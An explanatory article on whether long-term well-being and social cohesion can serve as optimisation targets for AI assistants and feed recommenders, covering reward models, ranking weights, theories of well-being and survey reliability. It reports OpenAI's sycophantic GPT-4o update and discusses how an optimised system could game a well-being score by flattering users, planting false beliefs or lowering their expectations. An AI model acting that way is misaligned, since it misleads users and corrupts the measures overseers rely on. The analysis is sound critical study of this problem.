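# Measuring long-term well-being and social cohesion as targets for AI systems

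## How a measure becomes a target for an AI system

Researchers have proposed long-term well-being and social cohesion as aims for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Long-term well-being is, roughly, how well a person's life goes over months and years. Social cohesion is how well a group holds together through ties, trust, belonging and willingness to cooperate. Both change slowly, and computer records don't capture either one directly. Developers, however, improve an AI system by picking a measurable quantity and adjusting the system until that quantity rises. A measure becomes a target when the system, or the team behind it, acts to raise or lower it.

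Two kinds of system come up throughout the debate. An assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a language model that answers people in conversation. A recommender system chooses and orders the posts, videos or songs a person sees. Developers mostly tune assistants on people's ratings of single answers, and recommenders on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. Ratings and engagement are both proxies, measurable quantities used in place of a good nobody can measure directly.

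### Training an assistant on comparisons

An assistant starts as a model that has learned to continue text. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then use preference training, the best-known form of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters compare candidate answers and indicate which they prefer, and how training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

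Human raters can't keep up with the number of answers a model writes during training, so developers usually build a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Developers adjust it until its numbers fit the raters' choices, commonly under this rule:

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

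If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so a score of 3 means that raters would probably choose that answer over one with a score of 2, not that the answer is good.

In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. These steps repeat many times, and none of them depends on what happened to anyone after the conversation.

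Commercial training combines several such scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each score shapes how the finished assistant behaves.

### Ranking a feed

A recommender works on items that already exist. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe a typical design. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate for this particular user, and many systems then reshuffle the top of the list for variety. Most of the personalising happens in the ranking step, where the score is typically a weighted sum:

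$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Each *p* is the predicted probability that the user will take some action if the item appears, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. Many platforms add terms for other factors, such as the credibility of the source.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is unusually open about how it ranks posts. It describes the final score in its "For You" feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and in August 2026 it published working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like. The example below therefore gives a like a weight of 1, copying the link 40, and pressing "not interested" −80. The −80 is a round number close to one a user later worked out from the code, and the probabilities are invented.

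| Post | Like | Copy link | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's garden | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.20 + 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.20 |
| An angry post about a politician | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.08 + 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.32 |

The angry post ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to reject it. If someone at the company decides that a copied link should count half as much, the garden post scores 0.16 and the angry post 0.08. The order flips even though the predictions about the user haven't changed.

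Companies often revise such decisions, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out about an earlier version of the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracked the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 some months later. He is one user who read the code with an AI model's help, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The angry post is a realistic example, since Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study which found that X's ranking wrongly treats outrage as interest.

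### Four uses of a measure

Ratings in preference training and clicks in a ranking formula are optimisation signals. Developers use them to train a model or rank content, so the system favours outputs that raise them. This is the most demanding use of a measure because it requires a value for every answer or post the system might produce, before anyone has seen it. A platform can estimate the chance that a post will earn a reply, but it has no comparable estimate of how the post will affect a reader's satisfaction with life.

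A team can also use a measure to decide whether to launch a change. It runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old, and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the change. The measure is then an evaluation signal, which the team uses to judge the system but not to train it. The team needs a value for each group of users, which is far easier to get than a value for each post.

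A team can also use the measure as a guardrail, setting a level it must not fall below while they optimise something else. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news service that has made its recommendations more politically diverse. Other teams will keep changing the product, and one might undo the gain without noticing, so the company limits how much any later change can reduce diversity.

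Finally, long-run monitoring evaluates a system without being tied to a launch decision. The same news service might survey its users regularly to check whether the diversity score still matches what people recognise as constructive disagreement, and whether hostility between political camps has changed.

A measure can shape an AI system without appearing in its code. Jonathan Stray's Partnership on AI post, *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, distinguishes the metric that managers give a team from the objective function, the code that scores the system's possible outputs. If a team ships only the changes that raise its metric, the product is gradually optimized for that metric, even if no model is trained on it.

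OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when the same measure is used both to train a model and to test it. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, then ran an A/B test that looked at the same kind of ratings, among other things. The results were good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The new version was markedly sycophantic, giving users unjustified agreement and praise, and the company began withdrawing it within days. A test based on user ratings is poorly suited to detecting that a model has learned to seek good ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good, which gives those problems something like the role of a guardrail.

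### Reliability, validity and effect size

Users of a measure need to know how noisy it is, whatever they use it for. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If a thousand people rate their lives from 0 to 10, their answers will differ partly because their lives differ and partly because of the weather, the previous question or a mistyped answer. If half of the variation is random error of this kind, reliability is 0.5. Researchers estimate reliability by repeating the measurement. They ask the same people again soon afterwards, reword the question, or have several judges rate the same thing.

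Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A very reliable measure can still lack validity. A platform can record to the millisecond how long a reader stays on an article, but if older people read more slowly, as Stray and colleagues point out, using that time to measure satisfaction will overstate how satisfied they are. Collecting more data does not correct this error. The usual checks of validity are indirect. They test whether the measure agrees with accepted measures of the same thing, whether it leaves out something important, and whether it differs from measures of other things.

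An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely people's scores spread. Suppose that after an A/B test one group rates its life at 7.1 on average and the other at 7.0, with a standard deviation of 2. The effect size is 0.1 divided by 2, or 0.05. Effect sizes let researchers compare a result on a ten-point question with a result in minutes per day. Random error in measurement lowers the effect size because it widens the spread of scores. With a reliability of 0.5, a true effect of 0.10 shows up as about 0.07.

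### Why clicks and instant ratings became the default

Clicks became a target because they are plentiful, even though few people defend them as a definition of the good life. Stray and colleagues say there is many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than data from surveys or paid annotation. A platform can question only a small fraction of its users, and only so often, but it can record every scroll at almost no cost. Comparisons between two chatbot answers are attractive for the same reason. Anderson and colleagues call them cheap to collect and easy to optimise, and business incentives such as retention goals also encourage their use.

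Late outcomes also pose what machine-learning researchers call a credit-assignment problem. Suppose a user has forty conversations with an assistant over a winter, changes jobs, and is happier in spring. It is unclear which of the assistant's several hundred answers training should reinforce, if any, since the new job may explain the improvement. According to Anderson and colleagues, training in such conditions tends to rely on whatever signal is dense and available. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) add in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that diary studies and panels that follow people for months are hard to run at scale, and that their results generally arrive after developers have built the model.

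There is also little research to draw on. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being published up to the end of 2024. More than half were conceptual, with no data of their own, and very few dealt with how people feel about their own lives.

Immediate signals do carry information, and for some purposes they are close to ideal. If someone asks for working code, an immediate rating captures most of what matters. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. When survey data is scarce, platforms can survey a few users, train a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and rank items for everyone by the predicted answers. Stray and colleagues report that this is common in industry. It makes survey signals as plentiful as clicks, but it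 adds another proxy because the system is now optimised for a prediction of what people would say.

### A quarrel with a friend

Immediate signals work worst when the pleasant answer differs from the useful one. Suppose a man quarrels with a friend who missed his birthday dinner, and tells an assistant about it that night. The assistant could say that he was right to be angry and that the friend owes him an apology. Or it could sympathise, ask whether he knows why the friend stayed away, and suggest ringing the friend. The man wants to hear that he was right, though mending the friendship would do him more good.

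If seven in ten raters prefer the first answer, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it about 0.85 points above the second, and training will move the assistant towards answers like it. The man gives it a thumbs-up and comes back the next evening to go over the quarrel again, so engagement rises too. Both proxies now reward the wrong kind of answer. If the two men are no longer speaking by spring, both have lost something, but no measure in the system will reflect it, and the friend never rated any answers.

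Some evidence suggests that real assistants have this effect. Denton and colleagues cite research by Myra Cheng and colleagues suggesting that sycophantic AI makes people feel less responsible in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. Willingness to repair a relationship falls well short of repairing it, but it is a closer measure of that outcome than a thumbs-up.

But the friend may have behaved badly, perhaps for years, and the man may do well to end the friendship. In that case the first answer is sound advice, not sycophancy. The rating can be the same in both cases, so it doesn't reliably distinguish them.

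### Five demands on a measure

A measure that could do better than clicks and instant ratings would have to meet five demands.

1. It arrives in time. Its value has to exist before the decision that depends on it. For ranking a feed that means a fraction of a second, for a launch perhaps a few weeks.
2. It is precise enough. The effects of a single change are often small, and random error must not drown them. How much precision is enough depends on how many people the team can measure and how small a difference it cares about.
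3. It responds to what the system does. A person's satisfaction with life moves with illness, divorce and unemployment. It may be an excellent measure of a life and still barely register a change to a feed.
4. It resists gaming. Measures tend to stop tracking their good once someone makes them targets, a regularity known as Goodhart's law. The optimising system is one source of this, and the people who supply its content are another. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and may strip them of the points that replies would earn.
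5. It tracks the good. When the measure rises because of something the system did, people's lives or their communities should actually be going better.

How strict each demand is depends on how the measure is used. An optimisation signal has to meet all five at the level of a single answer or post, and resistance to gaming is the hardest to achieve because every step of training adjusts the system to score better on the measure. A launch criterion can take weeks to produce a result and needs to be accurate only about averages. A yearly survey may come far too late to train anything, but a company can still use it to learn that it has been heading in the wrong direction. This works only if the survey tracks what is good, and checking that requires some account of what a good life is, on which theories of well-being disagree.

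## What long-term well-being is, and what a measure of it must track

Philosophers use "well-being" for whatever is good for a person in its own right. Money doesn't qualify, because it is worth having only for what it brings. Health may qualify, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that it is hardly all that matters. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) divides theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, a division that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. The differences matter for designing a measure because each family of theories favours a different way of finding out how people are doing.

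### Three families of theory

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, one of the best-known modern defenders of this ancient view, valued a pleasure by its intensity and its duration. If *h(t)* is how pleasant a person's experience is at time *t*, with pain counting as negative, then the well-being in a life of length *T* is

$$W = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt$$

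The natural measure is experience sampling, which asks people at random moments what they are doing and how they feel. With enough samples, the average answer multiplied by the length of the period approximates the integral. An old objection is that, on this formula, a barely conscious oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than any human if it lived long enough. Some hedonists accept that result. John Stuart Mill instead argued that some pleasures are better in quality, a difference that asking people how good they feel doesn't measure.

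According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this idea because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices seem to reveal what people prefer. Clicks appeal to platforms for the same reason. But Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure and causes a strong craving every morning, and imagined that the supply was free and unlimited. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, so a theory that simply adds up satisfied desires implies that addiction makes a life better. A feed that creates a habit of checking and then satisfies it works in a similar way.

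Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. The matching measure is a life-satisfaction question, which asks people to judge how their life is going overall. The philosopher L. W. Sumner based a theory of well-being on life satisfaction. However, people can only judge by what they know. A monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may choose to stay because he can't imagine working as a gardener, though he might have been happier outside. Some theorists reply that the best life is the one a person would want if fully informed, but no survey can ask about that directly.

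Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit people beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Critics call this élitist. Defenders can respond by putting autonomy on the list, or by counting an item only when the person also enjoys it or wants it. The matching measure is an index with several parts, and someone has to choose the parts and their weights. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a version by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that covers happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, character, relationships and financial security. Ruan and colleagues propose an index for judging AI systems that adds behavioural and administrative records to people's own reports, with safeguards to stop a gain in one area from hiding a serious loss in another. They have not tested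 it in the field, and they say that it is not a ready-made reward function.

### The experience machine

The most famous argument against hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a tank in which scientists stimulate a person's brain so that they feel as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. People choose their experiences in advance, and once inside they don't know that they are in a tank. Nozick thought it would not be good to plug in for life, because people want to do things and not merely feel as if they are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that humans did not make.

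Desire theories pass this test, because the person in the tank wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. But the measure that goes with them, asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, fails it. The man in the tank will rate his life 10 out of 10 because he thinks the novel exists, and sampling his mood will give equally positive results. The only way to detect the problem is to check something other than his reports, such as whether there is a book.

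In 1989 Nozick gave a version of the thought experiment without a tank. A man takes pride in his art, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it and snicker behind his back. His wife is unfaithful and his children detest him, and he never finds out. Few people would want that life for their children, however pleasant it felt. A sycophantic assistant can put a user in a mild version of this position. If it tells someone that their weak novel is brilliant, the writer's mood and satisfaction may improve for as long as they believe it.

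Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from reading, games or friendship when they value those things for themselves, so hedonism can explain why they recoil from a machine that offers only the pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as open and warns against dismissing hedonism because of one thought experiment. A developer who sides with the hedonists can disregard a deception that is never discovered and never causes harm, but other developers need some evidence about the user's actual situation.

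### Contentment with too little

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring how well people fare by their happiness or by how far their desires are satisfied. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes him as saying that a person who is hungry, homeless and ill can score high on either measure after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Philosophers call desires that have shrunk to fit bad circumstances adaptive preferences.

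In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women she talked with in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protected their food from flies, washed more often, and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, but they were also much more discontented. The programme could easily have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey, even though an index that counted nutrition and hygiene would probably have shown a success.

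Nussbaum's evidence is a set of conversations, so it can't show how often satisfaction and circumstances diverge like this. But the women were glad of the improvements and wouldn't have gone back to living as before. This suggests checking reported satisfaction by asking people who have lived both ways, since only they can compare the two. Nussbaum wants to keep a role for such judgements. She rejects both the view that every existing preference deserves equal weight in politics and the view that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them.

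Adaptation matters for AI because it may be easier to change someone's expectations than their circumstances. Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less for heavier work and didn't protest because she thought that was how things were. If a woman in a similar position asked an AI assistant about her pay, it could help her look for a better job, or it could persuade her that such wages are normal and that she should be grateful for what she has. Her satisfaction might rise either way, but persuading her is quicker.

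### Moments and whole lives

"Long-term" can mean "later". Anderson and colleagues use "long-horizon outcomes" for effects that can appear days, weeks or longer after a conversation, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. A developer could measure these by asking the questions later. But a person's life might also have a value that isn't determined by any series of good and bad moments, however long.

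Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and after many setbacks arrives at success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through midlife disasters into a miserable old age. With invented scores for each decade, they might look like this:

| Decade | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Total |
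|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising life | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 35 |
| Falling life | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 35 |

Bentham's formula ranks a rising life and a declining life equal if they contain the same total happiness. Velleman expects most people to think the rising life better. Nozick thought so too, and added that people would give up some total happiness to have their lives move in the right direction. Dorsey (2015) calls this the "shape of a life" hypothesis.

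Velleman thinks people who prefer the rising life would more likely explain their preference by the improvement itself than by an assumption that adults' joys and miseries run deeper than children's. A defender of simple addition could appeal to that assumption to argue that these people haven't really accepted that the two lives have equal totals. Velleman adds that if well-being simply accumulated, a happy fifteen-year-old would already have an amount of it that no later disaster could remove, which is not how people read the first chapters of a biography. His argument requires only that a reasonable person could judge the rising life better, because simple addition rules out that judgement from the start.

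Giving later decades more weight would make the sum favor the rising life. If the weights run from 0.7 for the first decade to 1.3 for the last, the rising life scores 37.8 and the falling one 32.2. Velleman thinks no such weighting can repair the sum. He imagines a politician whose years of struggle end in an election victory, and then the same politician whose struggle ends with a lottery win instead. His well-being at each moment could be identical in both cases, yet the struggle would be worthwhile in the first and pointless in the second. The same numbers would come in the same order, so no formula applied to them could distinguish the two lives.

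If Velleman is right, no number of mood reports can add up to the value of a life. A life-satisfaction question does better in one respect, because people can take their own story into account when they answer, but they answer before the story is over. The man who quarrelled with his friend over a birthday dinner may one day see the quarrel as the start of a more honest friendship, or as the end of one he wasted years on. If he has found other company, his mood next spring could be the same in both cases. This difficulty is probably small in an A/B test that lasts a few weeks, but it grows when people rely on an assistant for years.

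### The argument for optimising a measure

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one opt-in assistant mode optimised for long-term well-being. They don't commit themselves to any theory of well-being, and they regard several of the outcomes they care about as useful optimisation targets because validated questionnaires can measure them. Set out in steps, the case for optimising such a measure runs as follows:

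1. The system should promote its users' long-term well-being.
2. Among people as they now live, the measure tracks well-being, so that people with higher scores are generally better off.
3. The measure goes on tracking well-being when a system pushes on it.
4. Therefore, the system should push on the measure.

A person can hold any theory of well-being and still reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a theory has no direct moral implications. Someone might have demanding views about the good life and also believe that nobody may interfere with how others live. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet hasn't asked for help improving their life. Anderson and colleagues partly answer this objection, because users would choose the mode and could overrule its advice. This limits the premise to people who want this kind of help, and it reduces the risk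 of paternalism but doesn't remove it.

### What validation leaves out

Support for the second premise comes mostly from construct validation, which checks whether a questionnaire behaves as a measure of its subject should. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, identify three conditions that underlie it. The questionnaire should be based on a plausible account of what it measures. The pattern of answers should suggest that the questions do measure it. And the scores should fit what researchers already know about the subject.

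One of their examples is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, a widely used set of five questions. Its developers found that a single underlying factor explained 66% of the variance in people's answers, which suggested that all five questions measured the same thing. They also compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from a long interview about how active and interested in learning they had remained. The correlation was 0.43, which is adequate by the standards of the field but means that the scores and ratings shared only about 18% of their variance.

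Alexandrova and Haybron think the method is sound in theory. Scientists worked out what temperature is and how to measure it in much the same way, using each answer to correct the other. But Alexandrova and Haybron object that well-being researchers concentrate on the statistics and neglect what well-being is. Almost everything in this field correlates with almost everything else, so two measures can both pass the statistical tests even when they differ on what matters most.

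In data from a large global survey, people's evaluations of their lives tracked material prosperity more closely than their reported feelings did. Their feelings were more closely related to whether they had friends to count on, learned something new, or chose how to spend their time. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they respond more to income and good government. But that is a reason to prefer them only if income and good government matter more to well-being than friends and free time do. A hedonist could read the same data as evidence that income matters less than people suppose. Preferring life evaluations for this reason therefore assumes a view of the good life that nobody has tested or stated.

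The choice of questions can also build in such a view. The Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a popular 20-item measure of mood, has items for feeling alert, attentive and determined, but none for joy, sadness, anxiety or calm. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and used statistical analysis to cut it down, keeping enough words to give roughly the same results as the full list. A method suited to summarising a vocabulary is a strange way to decide which feelings matter. A system trained to raise the score would be rewarded for making users feel alert or determined, but not directly for making them feel calm.

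Alexandrova and Haybron illustrate this risk without documenting how common it is, and they allow that the mood scale may still be useful. They want researchers to test for "normative validity", meaning that a measure respects what is important about the thing it measures. At a minimum, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being gives any importance to what it measures. The Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?* makes a similar complaint about hidden value judgements but expresses optimism that a science of well-being can be objective.

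### From tracking to pushing

Better validation would not rescue the third premise, because validation studies look at people whose scores no system has been trying to raise. Suppose that a person's score is

$$M = W + B$$

where *W* is well-being and *B* is everything else that affects the answer, including false beliefs and low expectations. Let *W* have a standard deviation of 2 across the population and *B* a standard deviation of 1, and let the two be unrelated. The correlation between score and well-being is then 2/√5, or about 0.89, far better than most questionnaires could hope for. If a system finds it easier to raise *B* than *W*, it can still lift everyone's score by a point while leaving everyone exactly as well off as before.

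A system can raise *B* by giving people pleasant false beliefs, as in the experience machine, or by lowering their standards, as with adaptive preferences. Once developers train on a well-being questionnaire, it is as vulnerable to Goodhart's law as clicks are, which makes the third premise the weakest of the three. A team that uses the questionnaire only to judge a finished system depends much less on that premise.

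### Agreement on causes

Defenders of measurement can fairly reply that nobody needs to settle which theory of well-being is correct first. Hedonists value friendship because it is enjoyable, desire theorists because people want friends, and objective list theorists because it is on their list of goods, so all of them have reason to worry if an assistant leaves its users lonelier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hedonist and a desire theorist may agree on which things are good for people but disagree on what makes them good. Nussbaum likewise finds "considerable convergence" between her own list of central human capabilities and what informed people would want. One commenter on Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being* argues that the justification for a measure used in policy has to be political and pragmatic, and need not show that the measure rests on the best theory.

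This is a good defence of the second premise, and a good reason to watch for loneliness or ill health now. It gives less support to the third, since the theories agree about ordinary lives but diverge over deception and lowered expectations, which are shortcuts an optimising system might find. People can also agree on what causes well-being and still disagree about how much each cause matters. For example, someone might ask an assistant whether to take a well-paid job many miles from friends and family. Everyone accepts that money and friends both matter. But if the correlations in the global survey reflect causes, an assistant optimised for life evaluations would tend to favour taking the job, while one optimised for daily feelings would tend to favour staying. The developers of either could cite a validated questionnaire in support.

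## Life satisfaction: asking people to judge their lives

The simplest way to measure how someone's life is going is to ask them to rate it. Answering takes a few seconds, and the person decides how much money, friends and everything else should count. Governments also have decades of past answers to compare new ones with.

### Three ways to ask

The Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries, uses the Cantril ladder. In the wording given in *Sharing meals is associated with greater wellbeing*, people picture a ladder with steps from 0 at the bottom to 10 at the top. The top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst. Their score is the step they feel they stand on at the moment.

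Most official surveys ask about satisfaction directly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, publishes standard questions for statistics offices. The main one in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied".

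The Satisfaction With Life Scale, whose validation Alexandrova and Haybron criticised, measures life satisfaction with five statements. People rate their agreement with each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers average the ratings. Three of the statements are about the present: "I am satisfied with my life", "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "The conditions of my life are excellent". The other two are about the past: "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" and "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life".

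*The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2024) reached that conclusion by analysing the words of 1,581 UK adults to see how they interpreted the ladder. This may partly explain why life evaluations follow material prosperity more closely than daily feelings do. A company that wants to know whether its users are content, and not how successful they feel, would do better to ask directly how satisfied they are with their lives.

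### What governments do with the answers

By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting data on life satisfaction in nationally representative surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). Most use it for monitoring, tracking the average and the share of people who answer 4 or lower to detect discontent that figures on income or output miss. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has made life satisfaction one of seven headline measures that it updates every quarter.

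The UK Treasury also puts a price on life satisfaction, using a unit called the WELLBY, which is a change of one point on the 0–10 scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper* explains that the bottom of the range follows the value the Treasury already gave to a year of life in good health, and the top comes from academic estimates of what people would pay for more satisfaction. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the current edition of the government's main manual for assessing spending, keeps the WELLBY and refers officials to the earlier guidance for its value. A briefing by CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, puts the value at £15,920 in 2024 prices.

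The same method could be applied to an AI product. Suppose a company changes its assistant so that it more often encourages users to take their troubles to a friend. It gives the new version to a random half of a group of UK users, and over the next six months they rate their lives 0.02 points higher on average than the other half. If the company then gives the new version to a million people and the gain lasts six months, the total is

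$$0.02 \times 0.5 \text{ years} \times 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ people} = 10{,}000 \text{ WELLBYs}$$

At £13,000 each, that is worth £130 million, or between £100 million and £160 million across the Treasury's range. But if the test has a margin of error of 0.02 points either way, the value could be anything from nothing to £260 million, so the survey adds more uncertainty than the price does. The company compares two groups' answers to a general question about life, rather than asking users whether the assistant improved their lives. The Treasury's method also relies on such comparisons rather than on people's own guesses about causes.

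The Treasury's guidance describes a study of a British water company's customers, in which sewage flooding inside the home lowered life satisfaction by about half a point for an assumed six months. According to the guidance, estimates are less reliable for marginal changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema, because these barely affect how people judge their whole lives. Most changes to an assistant are closer in scale to these marginal changes than to a flood.

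Adding up WELLBYs can also hide who loses. A gain of 0.02 points for a million people cancels a loss of one point for 20,000 others, so a company that looked only at the total would see no change. Reporting the share of people at 4 or below alongside the average, as the OECD advises, would help reveal such a loss.

### How steady the answers are

Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 working women in Texas the life satisfaction question on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. They offered four answers, from very satisfied to not at all satisfied, instead of the 0–10 scale. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.67). Few lives change much in two weeks, so this is a fair estimate of reliability, and it implies that about 40% of the variation was random error. The correlation for the women's reports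 of household income was 0.96.

Earlier studies found correlations between 0.40 and 0.66 when people answered a single question twice within an hour. The five-item scale is usually more reliable because errors in separate answers partly cancel out. Two studies found correlations of 0.83 after two weeks and 0.84 after a month, although results over about two months ranged from 0.50 to 0.82. All these figures could be too high if people make the same error both times, for instance because they never use the ends of a scale.

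This much noise is a serious problem when measuring one person's life satisfaction. With a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.59, a single answer has a typical random error of about 1.3 points, so a user's move from 7 to 8 is very weak evidence of a real change. Averages over thousands of people are much less noisy, and Krueger and Schkade consider the reliability probably high enough for most research that compares groups.

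A highly reliable question can still fail to detect change. If people gave the same answer whatever happened to them, the question would be perfectly reliable but useless for testing a product. The Treasury's guidance reports evidence that between a third and a half of the variation in well-being within a population is fixed, presumably by genes; changes to an app won't affect that part.

### Politics before the question

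The question asked just before people rate their lives can affect their ratings more than a recession does. In 2008 Gallup was asking about 1,000 Americans a day to place themselves on the ladder, usually straight after questions about politics. In January 2009 it dropped the political questions for a random half of the sample, and those people placed themselves about 0.6 of a step higher than the rest. Deaton (2011), in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, calculated that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much. Before he corrected for the political questions, the average seemed to have more than recovered from the crisis by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising.

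Gallup removed most of the effect by asking people whether they were satisfied with their personal life before showing them the ladder, which reduced the gap to below 0.1. The OECD now advises statistics offices to put the life-satisfaction question near the start of a survey, after neutral items such as age, and never straight after questions about income or politics.

This is a problem for companies that survey users inside an app, because whatever the user has just seen works like a preceding question. Suppose a social network tests a feed with fewer political posts and asks about life satisfaction at the end of a session. Users of the new feed may give higher answers because they haven't just been reading about politicians, even if their lives are no better. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, since the change being tested causes it. An effect a tenth the size of Gallup's would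 still be three times the 0.02 points in the example above. The company can reduce this error by asking outside the app, on another day, and starting with a neutral question.

A company comparing its users with the general population also has to survey both groups in the same way. The OECD notes that people report higher life satisfaction by telephone than face to face, and that answers in web surveys are lower than either, though perhaps not by much. A company therefore can't show that its users are unhappy by comparing an online survey of them with a national average from interviews.

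Some older experiments suggested that answers were even more fragile. In *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and found that they reported higher satisfaction on sunny days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather first, apparently because people then allowed for its effect on their mood. Krueger and Schkade mention another study, in which finding a dime before filling in a questionnaire changed people's mood and their answers.

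Larger studies have mostly failed to confirm these effects. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) compared more than a million Americans' answers with the weather that day, and found that most weather conditions made no difference and the rest made very little. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap and colleagues, 2017) reports nine experiments, which found little sign that a passing mood changes how people rate their lives. The original weather study had fewer than a hundred participants, whereas Gallup's randomised test of question order involved about a thousand people a day for months. The effect of question order therefore deserves much more weight than the effect of sunshine.

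### Getting used to things

People can also adapt to a change, so that their satisfaction drifts back towards its old level. The best evidence comes from panel studies, which survey the same people every year and so record their satisfaction before and after events such as a wedding or a redundancy.

Lucas, Clark and colleagues used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (2003) found that satisfaction rose slightly around the time of marriage and then, on average, returned to its earlier level. People varied widely, with some staying more satisfied for years and others ending up less satisfied than before they married. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004) found that losing a job had a longer-lasting effect, with people recovering only part of the drop in satisfaction even after they found new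 work.

Researchers disagree about how much life satisfaction recovers after someone becomes disabled. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one who became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also studied British panel data and estimated that people recovered roughly 30% of the loss after a severe disability and 50% after a moderate one. In both studies, much of the loss lasted.

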